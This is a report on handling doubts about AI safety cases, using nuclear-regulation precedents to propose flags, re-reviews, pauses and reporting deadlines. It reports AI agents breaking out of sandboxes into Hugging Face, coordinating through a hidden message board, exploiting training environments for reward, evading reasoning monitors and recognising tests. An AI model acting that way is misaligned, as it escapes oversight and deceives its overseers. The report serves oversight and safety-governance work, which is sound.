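# Thresholds for re-reviewing, pausing or reporting AI systems whose safety cases are in doubt

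## What a safety case is and what it means to doubt one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and it later spread to offshore oil and gas, railways, military equipment and self-driving cars. Older safety regulation mostly consisted of design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could obey the rules without assessing whether its whole plant was safe. A safety case makes that assessment the company's job. The process starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. The company then argues that it is safe enough, a reviewer checks the argument, and a board or a regulator decides.

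Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed the same for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their main example is the decision to deploy a model, which can mean releasing it to the public or using it inside the company that built it. That decision rests on the argument, so a good reason to doubt the argument is also a reason to doubt the decision, even if nothing has gone wrong with the system so far.

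### The parts, on a small example

Suppose a developer wants its own staff to use a new model as a coding agent, and reasons that the model is safe because it is contained, monitored and well behaved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's layers of protection in roughly this way.

The top claim is that the model will not cause serious harm while staff use it for coding on internal systems. A developer can make such a claim numerical. For example, Buhl and colleagues sketch a sample case in which the risk of an event that kills a thousand people is unacceptable if its yearly chance is one in ten million or more. Sub-claims support the top claim, and each has its own evidence and assumptions.

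| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Contained: the model cannot reach anything outside its sandbox, a walled-off computing environment | Testers tried to break out and failed | Staff use the same sandbox that the testers attacked |
| Monitored: a monitor notices harmful actions in time for someone to stop them | The monitor caught 98% of the bad behaviour that testers planted | The model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing |
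| Well behaved: the model rarely attempts anything harmful | Good results on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend | The model behaves the same way when it does not recognise a test |

The argument connects these rows to the top claim, and it is easy to leave out. Here, the argument is that serious harm requires the model to attempt something harmful, the monitor to miss it and the sandbox to fail, all in the same task. To use invented numbers, if the model attempts harm in 1 task in 1,000, the monitor misses 2 attempts in 100 and the sandbox fails against 1 in 1,000, the chance of harm per task is 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.001, or two in a hundred million. At a million tasks a year, that is one harmful event in fifty years.

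The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. A model that has planned a harmful act may also have planned how to evade the monitor. Suppose the monitor misses half of the real attempts and the sandbox fails against a tenth of those. The chance is then 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.1, which is 2,500 times higher, or about fifty events a year. The conclusion would be wrong even if every test result in the table were accurate.

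### Defeaters, doubts and gaps

Safety engineers use the term "defeater", borrowed from philosophy, for a statement that, if true, would cast doubt on a claim in the safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself ("the sandbox has a route to the internet"). An undermining defeater challenges the evidence ("the testers attacked last month's sandbox"), and an undercutting defeater challenges the inference ("the layers fail together"). Usage varies, and *Assurance 2.0* (2020) also counts inadequate evidence as undercutting. The target matters more than the label because it determines whether someone has to fix the sandbox, repeat the test or rebuild the argument.

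People who write safety cases want them to succeed, so they tend to look for supporting evidence. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, as an example of what this confirmation bias can lead to. *Assurance 2.0* recommends searching for defeaters as deliberately as engineers search for hazards. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, add that reviewers must either refute each defeater with evidence or accept it openly as residual doubt, and that the top claim has no support until they have done so for every defeater. They also want a quick way to incorporate threats discovered after deployment, starting with the most significant.

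A defeater that reviewers dismissed may later prove valid. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording why reviewers included or dismissed each defeater, the assumption behind that judgement, and how bad the defeater would be if true. For example, a reviewer might dismiss the defeater "the monitor cannot follow the model's reasoning" because the current model writes its reasoning out plainly. If a later version reveals less of its reasoning, readers can see from the card that the reason for dismissing the defeater no longer holds.

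In this report, a doubt is a specific reason to think that a claim, an assumption or a piece of evidence in the safety case may be wrong. General unease about AI does not count. If the doubt proves right, the safety case has a gap, meaning a place where it does not support its conclusion because something is false, missing or out of date. A gap is material if it could change the decision that the system is safe enough to run. Many gaps are not material, including most mislabelled test logs.

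### How a case accepted yesterday fails today

The most obvious reason to doubt a safety case is that the model has changed. Developers keep training models after release and improve the software around them. The sample case by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer for a year of expected gains from better prompting and surrounding software, plus a set amount of further training. Once these changes use up the buffer, the developer must write a new case.

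The use can change while the model stays the same. If staff connect the coding agent to a customer's systems, the claim about internal systems is no longer true. Assumptions can also become false without any change to the model or its use, as when somebody publishes a new jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. To detect such problems, Buhl and colleagues recommend that if the case relies on the model refusing harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer should track the actual rate after deployment.

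Evidence that proves wrong is harder to catch, because there may be no event to notice. If a test contained a scoring error, the safety case was unsound from the start, whenever the error is found. Models that recognise tests pose a similar problem. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI disclosed in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report that accompanies a model's release, that the model showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation than its predecessor had. This makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence, though it does not show that the model behaves badly outside them.

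Finally, an incident elsewhere can reveal a hazard that nobody had considered. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. Any other developer whose safety case relied on a sandbox then had a reason to reopen it, even if it had changed nothing and had no incident of its own.

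### What AI developers actually write

All of this is easier when a proper safety case exists. AI developers produce several documents that resemble one. Their safety frameworks are company-wide policies, whereas a safety case concerns a particular system. System cards come closer, since they report one model's test results and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, and OpenAI writes Safety and Security Model Reports. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider these reports at least every six months for its most capable models, and it must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations raise the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which underlies the reports, applies to models deployed externally and only in some cases to internal use,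 so the coding agent in the example might well fall outside it.

OpenAI has begun to use the term. In September 2026 it called safety cases an "aspirational north star", in guidelines quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and by November it said it had introduced them. That month it also engaged outside assessors to complement its safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Mowshowitz, lists four claims that one assessor, Apollo Research, is to test: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These would serve quite well as sub-claims in a safety case. Mowshowitz is less positive about the September guidelines, and writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that even full compliance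 with them would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, make the more basic complaint that AI safety cases have drifted away from the engineering practice they are named after. Engineers start a safety case at the design stage and continue it until the system is scrapped. AI researchers mostly write theirs at the end, to justify deployment on the ground that tests found nothing alarming. The critics point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not only because test planes did not crash. They also criticise how AI safety cases are constructed. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why that evidence is enough. They warn of "paper safety",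 in which the document is used merely to rubber-stamp a decision.

The criticism is somewhat harsh on Buhl and colleagues, who call a safety case a living document and advise starting it early (the critics grant that they discuss this briefly). It also predates OpenAI's reviews before each stage of development and deployment. But it still matters when a safety case is in doubt. If a developer's whole case is that the tests came back clean, a doubt about the tests leaves the case with no other support. And if no argument connects a claim to its evidence, nobody has written down the assumptions that a later reviewer would need to check.

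Safety cases are widely used, but it is not settled whether they make systems safer. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they do, although most practitioners think they work. For this report, it is enough that a written argument gives doubters something specific to point to.

### Capability thresholds, incidents and doubts

Buhl and colleagues advised developers to update a safety case at regular intervals or in response to triggers such as a new jailbreak. They listed "when and how" to do so after deployment among the questions that still needed research. AI developers have other alarms that go off for related reasons, but these don't answer that question.

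The capability threshold is the best developed kind of threshold. It is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said that stronger safeguards are needed. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form, in which a model with capability X requires risk mitigations Y, and the developer delays if they are not in place. Nine of the twelve company policies surveyed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) contained such thresholds. Most also contained commitments to halt deployment or development, which METR describes as applying when a worrying capability emerges before the safeguards are in place. OpenAI's latest proposal would similarly have companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας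 για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

A doubt about the safety case means that the reason for running the system may no longer hold. This can be true even when no incident has occurred and the model has gained no new ability for a capability threshold to detect.

GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates the difference. OpenAI found that the model met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, applied stronger safeguards and released it, so the threshold worked as intended. OpenAI also reported that, in some tests, the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. That is a clear reason to doubt a safety case that relies on monitoring, but it falls outside the self-improvement category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set capability levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but left the undermining of safeguards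 among the areas still under study.

An incident is also different from a doubt about the safety case. If the coding agent tries to leave its sandbox and the monitor stops it, that is an incident, but the safety case may still hold. The case would be in doubt if such attempts turned out to be far more frequent than the developer had estimated.

In practice, concerns about a capability threshold and doubts about a safety case often arise together. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 in response to both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Before starting its largest run, OpenAI wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, which are both ways to repair a safety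 argument. Crossing a threshold can also create doubt by itself, if the accepted safety case said that the model lacked the capability it now has. From here on, this report covers doubts about safety cases, whatever raised them.

### Four possible responses

A developer facing doubts about a safety case can do four things. It can raise a provisional flag, which records the doubt and assigns it an owner and a deadline before anyone knows whether the doubt is justified. It can re-review the case, examining all or part of it again after it has been accepted. It can pause, stopping some or all of the system's training or use until stated conditions are met. It can also make a formal report, which is a notice that a rule or commitment requires it to send to a regulator or other authority.

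The decisions to flag a doubt, re-review the case, pause the system and report depend on different things, so they should not be treated as successive steps. Whether to flag depends only on whether the doubt is specific enough to investigate. A re-review is worth doing if its answer might alter the case. Whether to pause depends on how much harm the system could do while people are still investigating, and whether to report depends on what the rule requires.

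A ladder also delays protection. If a developer may pause a system only after a re-review has confirmed a gap, the system runs at full exposure until the question is settled. OpenAI's monitoring rules already reverse this order for the most serious alerts. Help Net Security reports that staff are expected to pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Ladders also discourage flags, since an engineer who thinks a flag inevitably leads to a shutdown will want to be very sure before raising one.

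So the responses can be combined in almost any way. In the coding example, suppose someone finds that the testers attacked an older version of the sandbox. The developer might flag this and have the test repeated within a day, without pausing the agent. It might instead adopt an interim measure, a restriction that lowers the risk until the doubt is settled, such as cutting the agent off from the company's most sensitive code. If the model is capable enough that one escape would be disastrous, the developer should probably pause it before repeating the test. If a rule requires the developer to report a suspected gap within a fixed number of days, it must meet that deadline even if the new test hasn't finished.

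## How nuclear regulators handle a suspected gap in a safety analysis

Nuclear regulators have had rules for handling suspected gaps in a safety analysis for decades, including mistakes found while a plant is running normally. In the United States, two agencies write these rules. The Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear laboratories, weapons plants and waste sites, which contractors run, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial power reactors. The department's procedure is the closer match for a doubt about a safety case because it begins when somebody suspects that the analysis is wrong. The NRC spreads the same work over several rules, most of which begin with a proposed change or with equipment that may not work.

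### The Department of Energy: declare on suspicion

Each of the department's more hazardous facilities has a documented safety analysis, which sets out the conditions and controls under which the facility can run safely. It is the local equivalent of a safety case. The federal rule on doubts about it is 10 CFR 830.203, reproduced in FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process*. A contractor that learns of a "potential inadequacy" in the analysis has four duties:

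1. Put the facility in a safe condition, or keep it in one.
2. Notify the department.
3. Determine whether the situation involves an "unreviewed safety question", and promptly tell the department the answer.
4. Submit an evaluation of the safety of the situation before lifting any restriction imposed under the first duty.

The rule sets no fixed deadlines. The deadlines come from the Department of Energy's advisory *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (edition 1C, 2022). A deadline binds a contractor once it is in the contractor's department-approved procedure, because the rule requires the contractor to follow that procedure.

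Staff may discover a potential inadequacy when they find that the facility differs from its description (the department's example is an analysis that describes three pumps in a facility that has two). An operational event may also expose one, or someone, possibly an outsider, may find a wrong input, an invalid assumption or a miscalculation. An equipment failure does not count if the analysis allowed for it, and the contractor just repairs the equipment. But if equipment loses its safety function for a reason outside the analysis's assumptions, the analysis is in doubt.

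To declare a potential inadequacy, the contractor needs a credible reason to think that the safety analysis might be wrong. Proof is not required, but an unverified opinion is not enough. Checking whether the information is valid should take hours or days, and at most seven calendar days unless the Department of Energy approves more. During that time the contractor should decide only whether the analysis is potentially inadequate, and should not delay the declaration to work out how serious the problem is or to design a tailored fix. The department adds that looking into a potential inadequacy is not a judgement on the contractor's performance, although failing to evaluate one properly could be. Putting this in writing is sensible because the procedure depends heavily on contractors reporting their own mistakes.

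A contractor that adopts a better analytical tool and gets different numbers does not have to declare every difference. Without this exclusion, upgrading the analysis would presumably risk getting a facility shut down. But if the new work makes it apparent that the existing analysis may be inadequate, the ordinary procedure applies.

### Restrict, notify, determine

Once the contractor has declared a potential inadequacy, it immediately decides how to put the facility in a safe condition. It can shut the facility down, stop work in the affected area, or add a control, such as posting people to watch for fires if the fire protection is in question. The facility may keep running if an evaluation shows that the equipment can still perform its safety function. The department does not have to approve these restrictions first, but it can order others once it receives the notice.

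The contractor then has up to seven more days for the determination. Staff treat the flaw as though somebody had proposed it as a change. In the pump example, they imagine a request to remove the third pump and work out whether the contractor could have approved it alone. Six questions decide this:

1. Could it increase the probability of an accident that the analysis already evaluates?
2. Could it increase the consequences of such an accident?
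3. Could it increase the probability that equipment important to safety malfunctions in a way the analysis already evaluates?
4. Could it increase the consequences of such a malfunction?
5. Could it create the possibility of an accident of a different type from any in the analysis?
6. Could it create the possibility of a malfunction of a different type?

If the answer to any question is yes, the determination is positive. For the first four questions, the increase has to be discernible. Most of these analyses sort accidents into broad bins, such as "unlikely" and "extremely unlikely", and the Department of Energy counts a move to a higher bin as discernible. An obvious deterioration within a bin also counts, for instance if a safety interlock faces harsher conditions than it was qualified for. The department's example for the sixth question is replacing a mechanical control system with a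 digital one, which could fail in a different way.

A positive determination means that the condition needs the department's approval, not that the facility is unsafe. The contractor should submit the evaluation within 30 days, and the restrictions stay in place until the department has approved it. The 30-day limit does not apply if the facility is already in a mode where the problem poses no hazard. A negative determination means that the contractor could have approved the condition without the department, and it can lift its restrictions after submitting the evaluation.

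A contractor that takes all the time allowed submits the evaluation 44 days after the first information. The restrictions should start by day seven, so they cover most of the analysis. Protection is weakest in the first week, because the guide leaves it to the contractor to decide whether to impose temporary controls while it checks the information.

If a problem will take more than a month to fix and there is a strong safety or programmatic need to keep operating, the contractor can ask the department to approve a "justification for continued operation". It sets out what the facility may do in the meantime, what extra controls apply, and what event or date ends the arrangement. It should last no more than 12 months, and the contractor cannot use it for planned new activities.

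The guide also covers cases where an outside assessment team raises many concerns at once and evaluating each one within days may be impractical. The contractor can shut down as a precaution, or agree with the department on a schedule that takes the concerns in order of significance. If an imminent hazard is apparent, the contractor must carry out the four duties without delay.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules

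The department's procedure derives from 10 CFR 50.59, the NRC rule on what a reactor operator may change without the NRC's prior approval. The operator compares a proposed change, test or experiment with the plant's safety analysis report. If the proposal meets any of eight criteria, the operator needs a licence amendment before going ahead.

| What the change affects | The operator needs an amendment if the change would |
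|---|---|
| Frequency of an analysed accident | cause more than a minimal increase |
| Likelihood of an analysed malfunction of important equipment | cause more than a minimal increase |
| Consequences of an analysed accident | cause more than a minimal increase |
| Consequences of an analysed malfunction | cause more than a minimal increase |
| Types of accident | create the possibility of a different type |
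| Results of malfunctions | create the possibility of a different result |
| Barriers that hold in radioactive material | exceed or alter a design limit |
| Method of analysis | depart from the method in the safety analysis report |

The first six correspond closely to the department's questions, and the last two have no counterpart there. "More than a minimal increase" dates from a revision of 1999. The rule had previously caught changes that might increase the probability or consequences of an accident at all, which sent a lot of trivial changes to the regulator. The industry's guidance, which the NRC endorsed, puts numbers on the phrase. An increase in accident frequency of up to 10% is minimal, and equipment can become up to twice as likely to malfunction. An increase in the radiation dose from an accident can use up to a tenth of the remaining distance to the regulatory limit, provided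 the result stays within the NRC's guideline for that accident. If an analysis gives 10 rem against a limit of 25, the distance is 15, so a change could add 1.5. (Offshore and rail regulators use less numerical tests of when a change matters.)

This rule covers proposed changes. When operators find that equipment is already degraded, they make an operability determination, deciding whether the equipment can still perform the safety function specified in the licence. Senior operators on shift do this promptly with whatever information they have, and engineers can refine the answer later. The operators cannot leave the answer undetermined, so if nobody has a reasonable basis for expecting the equipment to work, they have to treat it as inoperable.

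After that finding, the operator usually has a limited time to act. Reactor licences contain limiting conditions for operation, which 10 CFR 50.36 defines as the lowest levels of equipment capability or performance required for safe operation. When a reactor no longer meets one, the operator must shut it down or follow the remedy that the licence allows. For example, under a common type of licence for pressurised water reactors, an operator that loses one of two emergency core cooling trains has 72 hours to restore it. An operator that misses that deadline has six more hours to take the reactor out of power operation. If the licence gives no remedy, the operator must start preparing for shutdown within one hour and have the reactor out of power operation within seven. Aviation has comparable time limits for flying with known faults.

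The operator and the NRC agree on these times when the licence is written or amended, so they don't have to negotiate them while a pump is broken and the operator has a contract to supply power. But the NRC has let many plants calculate longer times from their current risk, up to a cap of 30 days.

Reporting has separate deadlines. Under 10 CFR 50.72, an operator must notify the NRC within one hour of declaring an emergency and within four hours of beginning a shutdown that its licence requires. It has eight hours to report an unanalysed condition that significantly degrades plant safety, and 10 CFR 50.73 also requires a written report on such a condition within 60 days of discovery. Of these categories, an unanalysed condition is the closest to a gap in a safety case, but many errors in the analysis don't have to be reported because they don't degrade safety significantly. A Department of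 Energy contractor must give notice earlier, when it only has reason to suspect a problem.

### What the 2025 and 2026 revisions changed

The Department of Energy last overhauled its procedure in 2020, when *Nuclear Safety Management* amended the process to make it more efficient. An older definition of an unreviewed safety question, in the department's *Unreviewed Safety Question (USQ)*, also covered any situation in which "a margin of safety could be reduced", but the current definition does not include this. In May 2026 the department proposed expiry dates for many of its regulations, but its *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) left out the part that contains this procedure, partly because the federal scheme for indemnifying nuclear contractors depends on it.

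A presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a rule that would loosen 50.59 in two ways, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Operators could use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often a reactor would suffer core damage or a large release of radioactive material, to show that an increase is no more than minimal. They could also change some methods of analysis without prior approval if they use an NRC-approved programme for establishing that models are credible. The NRC would then review the programme instead of each model.

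None of this was in force in autumn 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 26 February 2027 as the expected date for the final rule. It also listed a further proposal, covering operational oversight and other topics, with a final version due on 31 March 2027. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the NRC finalised a different rule, which lets applicants reuse data from government reactor projects, and described it as the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. The criteria and reporting deadlines above are therefore probably still in force, but anyone copying them in 2027 should check them again.

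### Hunterston B

The two gas-cooled reactors at Hunterston B in Scotland had cores built from graphite bricks, which formed the channels for the fuel and control rods. The bricks cracked as they aged under radiation and could not be replaced. The fear was that a severe earthquake could distort a badly cracked core and stop the control rods from going in. The safety case therefore limited the number of cracks, and in 2018 that limit was about 350.

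EDF, the operator, shut down Reactor 3 for inspection in March 2018 and found that cracks were appearing somewhat faster than its models had predicted. It later estimated that there were about 370, but the accepted safety case covered only up to 350. The reactor therefore stayed off while EDF did more inspections and modelling and wrote a new case, although there had been no accident and it would be hard to argue that a core with 370 cracks is very different from one with 350.

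Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation permitted a restart in August 2020, nearly two and a half years after the shutdown, but only for about six months of operation. Reactor 4, which had fewer cracks, had received permission for about four months the year before. EDF had retired both reactors by January 2022.

EDF's new case argued for allowing more cracks, which is some cause for concern, since a limit that always rises when a plant reaches it protects nobody. But EDF could not raise the limit alone, and it had to make its argument with the reactor off, so the burden of uncertainty fell on the company that wanted to run the plant. If the safety case had only promised to "monitor cracking closely", EDF and the regulator would have had to argue about whether 370 cracks were too many while the reactor was still running.

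The table below sets these arrangements against the four responses to a doubt about a safety case.

| Response | Department of Energy | NRC | Hunterston B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional flag | Declaration of a potential inadequacy | Operator's record of a degraded condition | Inspection finding that cracking was faster than predicted |
| Re-review | Determination on the six questions, then a safety evaluation | Operability determination; 50.59 review if the operator wants to keep the condition | New safety case, assessed by the regulator |
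| Pause | Safe condition, with restrictions until the evaluation | Limiting conditions for operation | Reactor off once past the crack limit |
| Formal report | Notice of the declaration, then of the determination | 50.72 within hours; 50.73 within 60 days | Results to the regulator, which had to permit the restart |

### What carries over to AI

A nuclear plant has a largely fixed design, a list of accident sequences that engineers have studied for decades, and a baseline that a regulator has accepted. An AI developer's models, by contrast, change every few months, nobody has a complete list of the ways they could cause harm, and in most cases the only people who have accepted the safety case work for the developer.

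Because of this difference, the tests based on small increases don't work for AI systems. To apply the NRC's 10% guideline to the coding agent whose testers turn out to have attacked an older version of the sandbox, the developer would need to know how often the agent would escape to begin with. In the earlier example, dropping the assumption that the safeguards fail independently raised the estimated risk by a factor of 2,500. An estimate that can change that much with one assumption can't show whether the risk has risen by 10%. The Department of Energy's broad bins require less precision, but somebody still has to put the accident in the right bin.

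The questions about new types of accident have the opposite problem, because they would send almost every update to a full review. A more capable model, or the same model connected to new tools, can nearly always do something that the safety case did not consider, so an honest reviewer would nearly always answer yes. Developers could reduce the number of reviews by borrowing another part of the Department of Energy's process, in which contractors exclude categories of harmless change in advance, with the department's approval. The department gives changes confined to office areas as one example. An AI developer could exclude changes to the colour of the chat window, but not further training.

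AI companies can still use the nuclear practice of treating a flaw as if it were a proposed change. Suppose a company discovers that it has been running an agent for a month in a sandbox that nobody had tested. If it would have refused an engineer's request to do this, or sent the request to a senior committee, then the discovery should go to that committee. The company doesn't need to estimate probabilities to apply this rule, but it does need a record of who may approve what, and a safety case specific enough to show that the sandbox test was part of the argument.

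The order of the steps also carries over. Declaring a possible gap on credible suspicion, restricting operations before evaluating it and lifting the restrictions only afterwards are ways of handling ignorance, so they should work at least as well where people know less. The time limits carry over less well. If the coding agent performs a million tasks a year, it completes about 19,000 in the seven days a contractor has to check whether a concern is real. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for its most serious alerts seems closer to what is needed for an agent acting on live systems, though seven days may be fine for a doubt about a low-risk chatbot.

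Putting a system in a safe condition is easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can stop serving a model in minutes and has no reactor core to keep cooling. But a reactor's licence already defines which shutdown states are safe, and AI developers would need to define their own safe states before a problem arises. A developer that withdraws a model from the public may still have staff using it, or training runs that depend on its output, so withdrawal does little good if the doubt concerns what the model does inside the company. If the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) have been released or stolen, the developer can't put every copy in a safe condition.

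Limiting conditions for operation transfer best to the equipment around the model. A developer could decide now that if the monitor goes down, the agent loses access to sensitive systems at once and stops altogether after four hours (an invented figure). It is harder to decide whether a monitor that is switched on works. Engineers can measure a pump's flow, and measuring it does not change how the pump fails. A monitor, however, may do much worse on real attempts to cause harm than on planted ones. An operability determination can therefore establish that the monitor is running and still performs as it did in testing, but it gives much weaker assurance about how the monitor handles real attempts.

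Hunterston is perhaps the best precedent, because the material in its core changed in service, the model of that change used by its operator, EDF, was somewhat wrong, and the safety case set a limit beyond which its argument no longer held. An AI safety case could set a similar limit on, say, the rate at which agents try to leave their sandboxes. But EDF could model how a given pattern of cracks would affect the core in an earthquake, whereas nobody can currently say how many escape attempts are tolerable. An AI developer could still use such a limit to force a re-review, with restrictions in the meantime, but staying under it would not be good evidence of safety.

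Outside approval is the hardest part for AI developers to reproduce. In the American procedure, the contractor can no longer decide to lift restrictions itself after a positive determination, and EDF needed permission to restart at Hunterston. An AI developer could copy every form and deadline and still be the only party that decides whether doubts about its safety case have been resolved. Outside assessors could provide some of the missing independence if the developer cannot lift restrictions without their approval.

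## Raising a provisional flag

Whoever raises a provisional flag should record the doubt, the claim in the safety case that it calls into question, an owner and a deadline. If a restriction would lower the risk with little disruption, the owner should impose it immediately.

Suppose an engineer finds two sessions in which the coding agent deleted files without mentioning this in its written reasoning, which is what the monitor reads. The flag might look like this (the details are invented):

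| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Monitored: a monitor notices harmful actions in time for someone to stop them |
| Doubt | The model's written reasoning may not reflect what it is doing |
| Evidence so far | Two sessions with unmentioned deletions |
| Owner | The engineer in charge of the monitor |
| Deadline | Three working days |
| Interim measure | A person approves every deletion |
| How to settle it | Compare reasoning with actions in 200 recent sessions |

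If the deadline passes without an answer, the doubt should go to re-review, because otherwise the easiest way to get rid of a flag would be to ignore it.

Naming the claim in doubt makes it easier to connect separate observations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had two warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders found that agents were using the message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. If the first team had opened a flag against the claim that agents cannot leave their sandbox, the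 June alert would have been further evidence against a claim already in doubt.

### How much evidence a flag needs

The bar for raising a provisional flag should be low, because an unnecessary check usually does much less harm than a missed gap in the safety case. If a check takes eight hours of staff time and a missed gap would take 10,000 hours to clean up, the check is worth doing whenever the doubt has more than an 8 in 10,000 chance of being right. (Both figures are invented, and staff hours are a poor measure of the worst outcomes.) The Department of Energy requires a credible reason but not proof, which seems about right for AI too. Two odd transcripts would meet that standard, but a general feeling that the model is sneaky would not.

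If the bar for raising a flag is higher, doubts whose importance only becomes clear later go unrecorded. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, found two security vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A company that records only demonstrated attacks could easily have dropped the matter before anyone found that combination.

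The usual response to a flag also has to cause little disruption. If staff can only stop an evaluation or let it run, they will tend to let it run when their evidence is thin. On 27 June, they might have been more willing to block the message board and have somebody investigate by the next day. The claim that engineers hold back flags that always lead to a shutdown is a judgement about how people behave, not a measured effect at AI companies, but it very likely holds in most workplaces.

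Sometimes the stakes justify a burdensome response to weak evidence. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. That is about the lowest standard of evidence a developer could use, but OpenAI still responded with isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the model's weights.

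### Indicators tied to claims

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires engineers to use safety performance indicators, so they don't rely only on somebody noticing a problem. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines such an indicator as a measured quantity and a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. A car maker may measure how smoothly its cars take corners, but this is a safety performance indicator only if a claim in the safety case depends on it.

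Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, set out the argument for relying on these indicators. Engineers define enough of them to cover the important claims, collect violations from the whole fleet, look for the root cause of each one and respond before anyone gets hurt. The response may be as mild as driving more slowly or as drastic as grounding the fleet. UL 4600 does not let a company rely only on lagging indicators, which count things that have already gone wrong. It also needs leading indicators, which give warning beforehand. For the coding agent, they might be:

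| Claim | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | Attempts to reach blocked addresses, per 1,000 sessions | Confirmed connections outside the sandbox |
| Monitored | Share of planted attempts that the monitor catches each week | Harmful actions that the monitor missed |
| Well behaved | Share of training tasks in which the model earned a reward by a forbidden method | Confirmed harmful actions, per million sessions |

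The indicator on forbidden methods would have been useful at OpenAI. Axios reports that in one training run, OpenAI's agents increasingly learned to exploit their environment when the proper tools failed, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it.

An indicator can stay within its threshold even when the claim it tracks is false, and a large safety case has too many claims for each to have an indicator. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose indicators for the indicators. If a loss occurs and no indicator lower in the safety case gave warning, the set of indicators was inadequate, which deserves its own flag. Underwriters Laboratories, which publishes UL 4600, also states that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety, so a company could presumably choose thresholds that it will never cross.

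Lagging indicators are particularly slow when accidents are rare. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, with a target of at most one sideways overrun per million taxi operations. An airport with 500 such operations a day would expect to wait more than five years for one overrun at that rate. Meanwhile, the operator might loosen the limits on how far the aircraft may stray from the centre line, to get more traffic through. If nothing bad happens, it might then loosen something else. Denney and Pai call this practical drift, and recommend measuring whether each safeguard still works as well as the safety case said it would. The equivalent for the coding agent might be staff who approve its requests ever faster until they no longer read them.

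Developers also have to decide how to combine new measurements with old ones. Suppose the monitor caught 980 of 1,000 planted attempts in testing, but only 15 of 20 last week. The combined rate is 995 out of 1,020, or 97.5%, which is above a 95% threshold even though last week's rate was only 75%. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a rule that lets confidence in a claim build up while an indicator stays within its threshold and cuts it immediately after a violation. The method represents each claim by three numbers that add up to one: after *r* successes and *s* failures, belief is *r*/(*r*+*s*+2), disbelief is *s*/(*r*+*s*+2) and uncertainty is 2/(*r*+*s*+2). Uncertainty is 2/22, or about 9%, for the 20 new attempts, compared with 0.2% for the original 1,000. Last week's result is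 therefore much weaker evidence, but it is easily enough to justify a flag.

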